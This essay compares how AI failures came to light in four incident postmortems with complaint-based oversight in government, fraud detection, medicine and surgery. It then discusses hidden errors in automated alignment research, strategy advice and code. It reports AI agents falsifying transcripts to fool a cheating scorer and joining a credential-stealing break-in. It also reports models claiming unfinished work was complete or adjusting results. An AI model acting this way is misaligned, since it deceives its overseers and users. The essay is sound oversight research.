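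Some of the records were also false. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the record differs from what the agent did. All of these cases were small, obvious trials of altering the record. Wijk and colleagues found no subtler ones but can't rule them out. The agents said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people, but false entries also mislead people who read the transcripts.

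No human could have read this much material in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators took some time to catch a number of its mistakes, found that it often took the side of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. They still think the investigation would have been impossible without it. One exchange about stolen credentials was enough to establish that something had gone wrong, but finding out what the agents had done, and why, took six days and about $400,000 of computing, and parts of the answer remained uncertain.

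### The four timelines compared

| | ChatGPT's flattery | Claude's infrastructure | Claude Code | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 24 April 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| First sign | Testers' unease before release | Users' reports, early August | Users' reports, early March | A team's observation, late May |
| Recognition | 27 April | Late August | By 7 April | 20 July |
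| Cause found | Provisional account by 2 May | By 12 September | By 20 April | Detailed account on 26 August |
| Repair | 28–29 April | Complete by 12 September | 7, 10 and 20 April | Tests stopped, 19–20 July |
| First sign to recognition | At least 3 days | About 3 weeks | Up to 5 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Onset to repair | 5 days | 38 days | 47 days | 69 days |
| Who raised the decisive alarm | Users | Users | Users, and tests for the last change | Hugging Face, with an internal alert |

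Some of these dates are rough. Anthropic started looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, but it's unclear when the company became convinced the problem was real, so the table gives the latest plausible date. For OpenAI's agents, the table uses the first message as the onset. If the onset is instead the start of the break-in on 11 July, recognition took nine days.

In each case somebody saw a sign early, usually within two weeks of the onset, but recognizing the problem took much longer because each sign had a harmless explanation. Testers might have disliked a new tone. Some customers always complain, and a steady number of mistaken complaints can hide a real fault for a long time, as the earlier calculation showed. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things. Experienced people accepted these explanations because most of them would have been right on most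 days.

The flattery came to light fastest, probably partly because it reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, was easy to see, and began with an obvious release to blame. OpenAI could also restore the previous version without knowing which change had caused the problem. Claude's infrastructure faults affected a small share of answers and followed no obvious event, so users had little evidence to cite, and Anthropic had to find the causes before it could remove them. Four cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

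Developers often release changes gradually so that a fault harms fewer people, and Anthropic plans to do more of this. But a gradual release also makes faults harder to notice. If 1% of users have a faulty version, the company gets about 1% of the complaints it would otherwise receive. It can partly make up for this by recording which version each complaint is about and comparing complaint rates between versions.

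Outsiders raised the decisive alarm in all three product cases, and they needed no special training to do so. The fourth case is weaker evidence that laypeople will notice, because Hugging Face had security staff and an AI-based monitoring system. OpenAI's own tools also raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but OpenAI had no rule requiring someone to stop the tests when a warning sign appeared.

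The company now expects staff to pause an activity when its new monitor raises a severe alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. After the flattery case, OpenAI also committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good. Both rules should help staff recognize signs of trouble sooner. They will also stop some sound models and harmless tests, and the company will be under pressure to relax them if that happens often.

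### The failures that nobody noticed

These four postmortems don't show what share of failures people notice, because a company can only write a postmortem about a failure it has recognised. The companies also chose to publish these accounts, and three of the four concern problems that users were already discussing in public.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, for the same reason. Suppose a developer introduces 20 faults in one month, and people notice 10 of them after a week and the other 10 after five years. Someone who examines the record 18 months later will find only the 10 faults noticed after a week, and may conclude that faults rarely go unnoticed for long.

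These cases suggest that the record is missing others. Claude's first infrastructure fault affected a small percentage of requests for more than three weeks, and Anthropic began investigating at about the time that fault was getting worse and another was starting. If the first fault had stayed small and nothing else had gone wrong, complaints might have remained within the normal range. OpenAI found its agents' earlier misbehaviour only because a break-in gave it a reason to search. Anthropic discovered the January 2026 break-in by a Claude model only when it went back through old transcripts.

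Complaints also leave out people who are harmed but stay silent, a familiar problem in medicine and other fields. People like those who wrote to Altman in March 2025 are even harder to count, because they thought the fault was the best thing about the product.

A developer could estimate how many faults it misses by planting errors, as the experimenters did. It might give a small share of users a version with a mild, known fault, such as a slightly worse memory, and record how many complain and how long its staff take to recognise the problem. The developer would need users' consent to give them worse service, and users who know about the experiment may look harder for faults than others do. The result would also apply only to the kinds of fault the developer thought to plant.

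## Human institutions that rely on complaints

Governments, companies and hospitals depend on experts whose work their overseers can't judge. A legislator can't redo a drug regulator's statistics, and a patient under anaesthetic can't watch the surgeon. One way institutions deal with this is to rely on complaints, and researchers have measured how much complaints miss in fraud and medicine.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

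*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine the agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy.

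McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators need only enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests, and don't have to master the technical details. He expects politicians to prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints, because other people do the searching, the problems they report matter to voters, and politicians can take credit for solving them.

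Whether an inspector finds more bad decisions per file by following complaints or by reading files at random depends on whether the people affected can recognise a bad decision. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 100 of them bad. An inspector who reads files at random will read about 100 for each bad decision found. Now suppose people complain about 20 of the bad decisions and, mistakenly, about 80 good ones. An inspector who reads only those 100 files will find one bad decision in every five. Random inspection would find more per file only if people recognised so few bad decisions that the 80 mistaken complaints came with fewer than one justified complaint a year. But 80 of the 100 bad decisions in this example draw no complaint, and only random inspection can find those.

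Oversight that relies on complaints also takes work to set up. McCubbins describes a 1946 law that requires agencies to announce when they are considering a new policy, take comments from anyone interested, and link their decision to the evidence. Without such rules, many people would learn of a decision too late to object.

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that people who raise alarms have their own interests, so their reports are not necessarily credible. A report deserves more trust if the group making it spent money or effort to do so, would suffer for lying, or is known to want what Congress wants. Congress can often allow for bias because it usually knows more about what an environmental group or a coal association wants than about what current air-quality rules achieve.

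Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, fails almost completely when the wrongdoing is secret. Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, describes how the FBI ran smear campaigns against civil rights activists, opponents of the Vietnam War and many others from 1956 to 1971. A target who lost friends or a job had no easy way to trace the damage to the FBI. Some overseers also preferred not to know. When the head of the CIA tried to brief a leading senator in 1973, the senator replied, "No, no, my boy, don't tell me". Congress investigated the intelligence agencies thoroughly only after newspaper articles in late 1974 accused the CIA of spying inside the United States.

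Complaints can alert overseers to a problem without getting it corrected. McCubbins notes that overturning an agency's decision takes a new law, so an agency that pleases the president or one chamber of Congress may keep its policy however many people object.

### Fraud that comes to light through tips

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated in which people defrauded their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

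A tip needs much less expertise than an audit. A supplier who hears that a rival is paying the purchasing manager can report it without seeing the company's accounts. But tips are slow:

| Cases | Median months before detection |
|---|---|
| All | 12 |
| Exposed by a tip | 12 |
| Exposed by automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 |
| Exposed by surveillance or monitoring | 6 |
| Organisation had a formal reporting channel | 11 |
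| Organisation had none | 17 |
| Committed by an ordinary employee | 8 |
| Committed by an owner or executive | 23 |

These differences don't show that more monitoring would halve the delay, because monitoring may catch the simpler frauds, and organisations with a reporting channel may be better run in other ways. The gap between employees and executives is still worrying, because executives also caused larger losses, with a median of $475,000 against $50,000 for employees. Executives can override controls, and their subordinates have more to lose by speaking up.

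ACFE also found that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. It lists refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a supplier or customer among the signs associated with the largest losses. The 84% figure is weaker evidence for watching behaviour than it seems, because it doesn't show how often honest people display the same signs. Plenty of honest people skip holidays, and investigators who already know that someone stole will remember odd behaviour they once ignored.

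### Estimating the fraud that nobody finds

ACFE's cases are all frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. The collapse forced Andersen's other clients to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and the clients' own staff had strong reasons to look for other scandals.

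The method compares those clients with other large American companies. It makes two assumptions: that misconduct had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The share that people catch in normal times is then:

share caught = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at Andersen's former clients

The researchers counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One measure was restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that were wrong for more than clerical reasons. Their results imply that about 14.4% of 353 former Andersen clients and 4.9% of 2,404 other companies made such corrections. The second rate is 34% of the first.

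Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of corporate fraud is caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%, so about two-thirds goes undetected. Estimates across four measures of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%, though the lowest is based on only 21 cases. They use "fraud" loosely, since companies usually settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

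The evidence supports the first assumption well. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct. The second assumption is probably false, because some frauds will have escaped even this scrutiny. That would make the true share caught lower than 33%. The estimate also covers every route to detection, including auditors, regulators and the press, so complaints alone must catch a smaller share.

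An organisation that uses AI could apply the method without waiting for a scandal. Suppose the hospital picks 100 of its software's 1,000 modules at random, inspects them intensively and finds faults in six. Over the same period, ordinary use exposes faults in 18 of the other 900, or 2%. Ordinary use then catches at most about a third of faulty modules, since even the intensive inspection may miss some. Choosing the modules at random satisfies the first assumption, and unlike an experiment with planted errors, this one counts faults that arose naturally.

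### Side effects that nobody reports

Trials before a drug goes on sale are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators ask doctors and patients to report any that appear later. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 medicinal products that companies or regulators had withdrawn from sale because of adverse reactions.

However, most side effects are never reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered studies that searched intensively for side effects and checked how many had been reported in the ordinary way. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, a later paper, summarises the results. Across the 37 studies, from 12 countries, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In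 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

Some of this gap may come from doctors who didn't connect the symptom with the drug. That can't explain all of it, because people also fail to report harms that are hard to overlook. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which about 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting rates can be much higher. In a study at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

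Newer reviews have examined the reasons for underreporting rather than estimating its rate again. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between underreporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) studied why patients don't report.

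If people report 5% of harms, as in the earlier example, the hospital's AI causes about 60 harmful decisions before the third report arrives. At the 6% reporting rate implied by Hazell and Shakir's median, it causes 50. If the hospital could match the Australian centre's reporting rate, the number would fall to about four.

A small number of reports can still be enough if the harm is distinctive. Four percent of 674 episodes is about 27 reports. If most of them named the same new drug, a regulator would have good reason to investigate, whereas 27 reports of headaches would mean very little.

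Organisations that pass on reports may also distort them. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes documented incidents in which drug companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported to regulators.

### Complaints about surgeons

Few patients can tell whether a surgeon operated well, and their complaints are often about something else, such as rudeness to the staff or an intimidating manner. William Cooper and colleagues asked whether surgeons who receive such complaints also have worse results.

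The study compared complaints about surgeons in the two years before each operation with what happened to the patient afterwards. ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, says the data came from seven academic medical centres and covered 2011 to 2013. Of 32,125 patients, 11% had a complication. OR Manager (2017) reports that the complication rate was 13.9% higher for the quarter of surgeons with the most complaints than for the quarter with the fewest, after adjusting for differences between patients, surgeons and operations.

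So laypeople can pick up a real sign of bad work even when they can't assess the work itself. Nurses may be slower to warn a surgeon who humiliates them, or a surgeon who is careless with people may be careless in other ways. The study can't establish whether either explanation is right, and it doesn't show that better manners would reduce complications.

Complaints are also a weak sign of complications. If surgeons with the fewest complaints had complications in 10.3% of patients, those with the most would have them in 11.7%. If each quarter of the surgeons treated a quarter of the patients, a hospital that monitored only the quarter with the most complaints would cover about 27% of the complications, compared with 25% for a quarter chosen at random. Complaints are a reason to look more closely at a surgeon, but they are a poor basis for deciding that the others are safe.

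Counting complications directly is slow, though. A surgeon with the higher rate would have to perform about 1,900 operations before the excess was twice what chance alone would typically produce. Complaints may give a hospital a reason to look sooner, especially if it pools them. *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule* describes a database of complaints about more than 60,000 American physicians. A centre at Vanderbilt University uses it to find physicians with far more complaints than their peers.

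HealthDay (2019) describes a later study by Cooper's team of 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons. Patients whose surgeons had drawn more reports of unprofessional behaviour from coworkers may also have had a higher risk of complications.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Much like Congress or a hospital board, overseers of AI depend on what the people affected recognise and report. They are better off in one respect, because many copies of an AI make the same mistake.

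Suppose a surgeon who performs 300 operations a year makes a certain error once in 10,000 operations. The error will happen about once in 33 years, so nobody will see a pattern. If an AI makes an error once in 10,000 cases and handles ten million cases a week, it makes that error 1,000 times a week. Even if people report only 6% of the errors, the developer gets 60 similar reports a week. Its engineers can often rerun the same case, and a fix reaches every copy at once.

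Using one model everywhere also removes the comparisons these institutions depend on. The Vanderbilt centre finds risky physicians by comparing them with other physicians, and Dyck and colleagues needed companies with a different auditor. If every hospital used the same AI, its faults would be part of the normal complication rate and no hospital would stand out. Keeping some hospitals on another supplier's system, or on an older version, would keep a comparison possible.

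### Where it fails

More than half of fraud tips come from employees, who see what their colleagues do every day. If a company replaces most of its accounts department with AI agents, it loses many of the people who would have reported a fraud there. The agents could watch one another, but they might not report what they see. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack.

Complaints are also slow, because someone has to recognise the harm, decide to speak up and find a person who will listen. ACFE puts the typical cost of a fraud at $9,400 a month, so hearing about one a few months sooner saves a company a useful amount. An AI agent with access to the same accounts could move as much money in an afternoon as a typical fraud takes in a year, before anyone complained.

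Complaints expose wrongdoing, and the prospect of them also deters it. McCubbins argues that officials anticipate how Congress will react and stay within limits to protect their programmes and careers. Deterrence does not prevent an AI's honest mistakes. A scheming AI might respond to it by choosing harms that nobody would recognise, much as human fraudsters usually try to hide what they have done. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment.

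The surgeons' result may apply least well to AI. Patients' complaints were informative because bad manners and bad results tended to occur together. Developers train AI models to be polite, so a model can be patient and kind while giving dangerous advice, and its users lose the sign that Cooper's patients responded to. An AI could also talk people out of complaining without intending any harm. If it mistakenly treats the strange dose as correct, it will defend the dose and could persuade a worried patient that it is normal. Users may also like the fault, as some ChatGPT users were delighted by the flattery that others complained about.

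A hospital could avoid part of this problem by ringing a random sample of patients each week instead of waiting for complaints. It could ask specific questions, such as whether a pharmacist had changed a dose or whether the patient had gone back to a doctor with the same symptoms. Patients can answer these even if they are satisfied with their care and know no medicine. Such calls are a small form of police-patrol oversight, and the hospital would have to pay for them even in weeks when it found no problems.

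## Research, strategy and code with errors that do not show

The hospital's weekly calls would work because patients know what happened to them. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an argument that an AI is safe to deploy, a ten-year business plan, or a security hole that no attacker has used yet. Learning from consequences is also hard in each case, for different reasons. A mistake about the safety of a powerful AI may show only after nobody can correct it. The results of a strategy come late and have many causes. Insecure code can run for years without causing harm that its users would notice.

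### How safety research could mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a leading plan for aligning very advanced AI, in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and each generation of agents helps establish whether the next is safe. At every step, the researchers produce an overall safety assessment, in which they estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, they deploy the agent, and it joins the work on its successor.

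Bowkis and colleagues argue that even with honest agents, the assessment could contain errors that nobody has noticed, and the researchers could deploy a dangerous agent while confident that it is safe. They set aside two other ways this research could fail. An agent that was already scheming could sabotage it, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case the researchers would know they had failed and could stop.

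Because researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm, they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the advanced AI itself.

That judgement is what the paper calls a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because few people could write down what makes something a bus, but people still get it right. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Other examples are combining the evidence from many studies into one estimate and deciding which lines of research to pursue.

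If the people who grade an agent's work on these tasks share a blind spot, the people who review it later probably have it too. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the shared error, but here the first real test may be deploying a misaligned AI that doesn't let anyone correct it. The risk also adds up over generations. If each generation's assessment had an independent 3% chance of being badly wrong in this way, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations would be 26%.

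Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find it harder to spot the errors of AI agents:

- Training for human approval weeds out the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
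- Agents that share training data, or are copies of one model, tend to be wrong together.
- Agents can produce much more research than people can read carefully, and a larger pile of evidence has more hidden connections in it.
- An argument for the safety of a very advanced AI may rest on concepts that no human can follow.

Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Researchers have measured shared errors between models, as in the tests of AI checkers. The strange file name is a weaker example, because anyone who notices it can fix it, and a second AI might well notice it. The last reason is a guess about arguments nobody has written yet. A proof assistant wouldn't help with them, because nobody has a formal statement of "this agent is not scheming" for it to check.

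### Ten studies with one assumption in common

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their next agent is scheming, and they run ten studies. A scheming agent would have a 50% chance of passing each study, and an agent that isn't scheming would pass them all. The agent passes all ten. If the results are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

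But perhaps all ten studies rely on the same theory of how a model acquires its character. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every study. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Another ten studies of the same kind would hardly change this figure, since almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong.

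A reviewer who read the ten papers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. The developers in the example know about the shared assumption and can quantify it, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that many shared assumptions will be hard to identify, and that the pattern could change suddenly. If an agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

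Developers could ask an agent to pick out a handful of key papers, which would make the connections easier to trace, but they would then have to trust its choice. Debate doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and experts disagree about some of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where analysts map which pieces of evidence depend on which. They don't estimate how likely the whole failure is.

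### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He sorts research into three classes:

| Class | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| A number that goes up | One agreed measurement | Making a model reward hack less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a method of oversight helps human judges |
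| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how a future AI might become dangerous |

Normal science, such as biology or physics, involves many fuzzy questions, including whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them, because a wrong interpretation usually leads to a prediction that fails. In conceptual research, people argue and come to a view but never find out whether they were right. He thinks their record there is poor, and points to the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics.

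Carlsmith would therefore automate the testable research first. Many automated researchers could run experiments on debate, tools for reading a model's internal activity, and ways to detect scheming. People would then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an automated researcher as good as the top human experts without any major conceptual advance, and that it could help with the remaining work.

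The order makes sense because it puts off the work that people are worst at judging until they have better tools. But it may not separate the two kinds of work as cleanly as Carlsmith hopes. Testing a model for bad behaviour looks routine, but the agent doing it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such small judgements feed into the large ones. Carlsmith grants that a case for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. An unnoticed mistake would do the most damage at that step.

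Testing an oversight method on conceptual questions is also difficult, because the experimenters need to know the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using judges who lack expertise, and also using finished research problems that are too recent for the AI to have seen the results in training.

### Leike's optimism and a reply to it

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), an essay by the Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, makes an optimistic case from recent experience. During 2025, models from several companies behaved better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. Leike found that simple changes to training had large effects. But he admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending much of the year on them.

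He doesn't think this has to block automated alignment research. People need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it; they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. Because the research is their own speciality, they will be able to read and understand what such a model is doing. Many areas of alignment research also already have a measure of progress.

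One such measure, called performance gap recovered, comes from experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model scores 90% if it trains on the correct answers. If the strong model trains only on the weak model's answers, many of them wrong, and still reaches 81%, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. Researchers hope that people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves in a similar way. One reader objected that this number is easy to compute but doesn't reflect the hard problem. This is a reasonable objection, because calculating the gap requires a full set of correct answers, which people won't have when the work is too hard for them.

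Leike also suggests a way to do research that depends on taste, a feel for which ideas are worth pursuing. The models could try many things, people could pick out the interesting results, and the models could then replicate those results many times.

Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, replied in the comments. He argued that human science is reliable because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. That protection disappears if one model or a few closely related models do most of a field's research. He added that nobody can inspect the fuzzy judgements separately because they are part of every step. Whenever a model writes the code for an experiment, for example, it chooses what to plot and which patterns to mention. He also worried that as models go beyond what humans have done, there will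 be fewer human examples to keep their judgement sound.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry. He expected a period in which people would still evaluate the important results and could adjust the models' instructions to get round shared errors. He thought most of the small judgement calls don't matter much.

Pfau's point most weakens the case for replicating results. A few repeats will probably expose a mistake if a model misreads a graph in one run out of ten, but if it misreads that kind of graph every time, a hundred repeats will all agree. Leike's answer is reasonable while people can still judge the important results, but Bowkis and Pfau are mainly concerned with what happens once they can't. Some of Leike's evidence is also weaker now. In January he thought that models' awareness of being tested had only a small effect on audit scores, but AISI later found that a pre-release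 Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test, which makes a good score less reassuring.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 account by Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as an early sign of the problem. Greenblatt had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, or played down problems they had run into. When he had them build working attacks on software, they sometimes simulated part of the attack and reported a full success. He would feel that a project was going well and later discover that much less had been done than he thought.

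Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but not reliably. The first copy's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work was complete, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the model cheated could get better reviews, since the model accomplished less but described it more impressively.

Greenblatt suspects that training had rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders couldn't check well. He doesn't believe they were scheming, and he agreed with a commenter that they would generally admit to a problem if someone asked them directly. Asking would be a very easy way to notice a failure, but it doesn't always work. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote a paper with Claude's help and found that it had been adjusting results to make the graphs look right. After a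 few days of corrections, he asked Claude to look for more mistakes and it found none, though it had left part of the uncertainty out of a graph and smoothed the curve. Schwartz could catch this because he knew how to make the graph himself.

These are the impressions of two expert users, who both used models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt was also deliberately working near the limit of the models' abilities. He gave about a 70% chance that such behaviour would become much rarer within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on work where even experts disagree about the right answer.

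### Strategy gives too few results, too late

Suppose a hospital group's board asks an AI whether to merge with a rival. The AI recommends the merger, the board goes ahead, and six years later the group is losing money. The merger may have been a mistake, or a shortage of nurses may have hurt every hospital in the region and the group would have done even worse alone. The board can't tell from the loss alone, because it can't see how the group would have done without the merger.

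Byrnes is right that a company will eventually notice a head of marketing who brings in no customers. Most bad advice is less extreme. An adviser who is right 55% of the time on difficult yes-or-no decisions would be worth having, while one who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss. Most boards will never make enough of these decisions to tell the two advisers apart.

To see how many, make things as easy as possible. Every decision turns out clearly right or clearly wrong, and the outcomes are independent. The board wants a pass mark that a coin would reach no more than 5% of the time and that the good adviser would reach 80% of the time. Over n decisions, the coin's share of right answers varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so the pass mark has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. The adviser's share varies around 55% with a standard deviation of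 √(0.55 × 0.45)/√n, or about 0.497/√n, and the pass mark has to be 0.842 of these below 55%. The two requirements meet when:

√n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497) / 0.05 ≈ 24.8

This gives n ≈ 617, with a pass mark of 329 right answers. The same formula gives the numbers for other advisers:

| Adviser is right | Decisions needed | Years, at ten decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | about 3,860 | 386 |
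| 55% | 617 | 62 |
| 60% | 153 | 15 |
| 70% | 37 | 4 |

By symmetry, the board would need about 37 decisions to recognise an adviser who was right only 30% of the time. It would immediately notice a strategy that bankrupted the hospital. So a board can notice terrible advice, but not advice that is merely worse than it looks.

Real decisions are harder to learn from than these. Ten decisions made in the same year share the same economy, so they tend to turn out well or badly together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes would multiply the number of decisions needed by 1.9, to about 1,170. A simple count also treats all decisions as equally important, although an adviser could be right about nine minor ones, such as where to build a car park, and wrong about a major one, such as a merger.

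An AI's developer has more cases to judge it by than the board does. If 1,000 hospital groups each ask the same model about ten decisions in a year, the developer has 10,000 cases. But it still has to wait for the outcomes. By the time the mergers have succeeded or failed, the developer will have replaced the model several times, and the results will apply to a version that nobody uses any more. The cases may also affect one another. If the AI advises every hospital in a region to hire more nurses, the advice may fail because so many hospitals followed it. A randomised trial would help to separate the effect of the advice from everything else, but few boards would let chance decide whether they merge.

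### When to trust an expert's judgement

If an adviser's record is too short to judge them by, a board might rely on their expertise instead. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

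Nurses who look after premature babies meet both conditions. They can learn to recognise an infection before blood tests detect it, because there are real signs and the baby's condition soon shows whether the nurse was right. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't meet them. Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, since people can feel just as sure where there is nothing to learn.

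Business strategy is mostly more like political forecasting than nursing, because its outcomes follow less regular patterns. An AI may have read about more mergers than any consultant, which helps with practice, but that doesn't make the outcomes more regular. The board has the same difficulty judging the AI, because its members will see only a few mergers in their careers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He was often right, because he was spreading the disease on his unwashed hands. Similarly, if an AI predicts that a clinic will fail and the board responds by cutting the clinic's budget, the cut may make the prediction come true.

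A board can shorten the wait by asking for predictions along with the advice. The AI might make twenty predictions about what will happen within six months if the merger is going well, such as how many surgeons will leave. At that rate, ten decisions a year would give the board 600 predictions after three years, although predictions about the same merger would hardly be independent. A good record would suggest that the AI understands hospitals, but it wouldn't establish that the merger was better than the alternative.

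### Code that works until someone attacks it

Code often gives much faster feedback than strategy. If the booking page crashes, the hospital knows within minutes. But a security hole has no effect on ordinary users, because they never do the odd thing an attacker would do, and an attacker who finds the hole has every reason to keep quiet.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and estimated the time between the change that introduced each one and the change that fixed it. The average was about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic.

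The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution with an average of four years, so half the vulnerabilities last longer than 2.8 years and about 8% last longer than ten. This also means that a given vulnerability has about a 22% chance of being fixed in the next year, however old it is. On this evidence, a vulnerability that has survived for ten years is no closer to discovery than a new one, although people often assume that code which has run for a decade has had its problems found and fixed.

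These figures leave out vulnerabilities that are still hidden. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the vulnerabilities fixed each year was rising, partly because the code was getting older. Fuzzers, which test a program with many unusual inputs to see if it breaks, are good at finding memory errors but had not significantly shortened the time those errors stayed in the code.

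In 2026, AI systems began to find errors that had gone unnoticed for many years. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind the software that starts up most servers. The flaw let an attacker take over a machine starting up over a network, before its operating system had loaded. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the faulty code dated from April 2008. Since then, maintainers had revised it four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Anthropic expects that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use.

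Four flaws in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large physics equipment, had existed for between 14.5 and 31.5 years. An AI system found them in three hours and 49 minutes, according to a security consultant quoted in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026). In October, researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. Sabin reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) that these flaws had also existed for decades and would let an attacker take control of a server without a password. Wikipedia took some services offline until it could install the fix.

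Researchers found these flaws by inspecting code, not from complaints. This supports using AI for inspection. It is also evidence against relying on use to reveal such flaws, since millions of people had used the software for years. The findings don't show how many flaws the AI systems missed.

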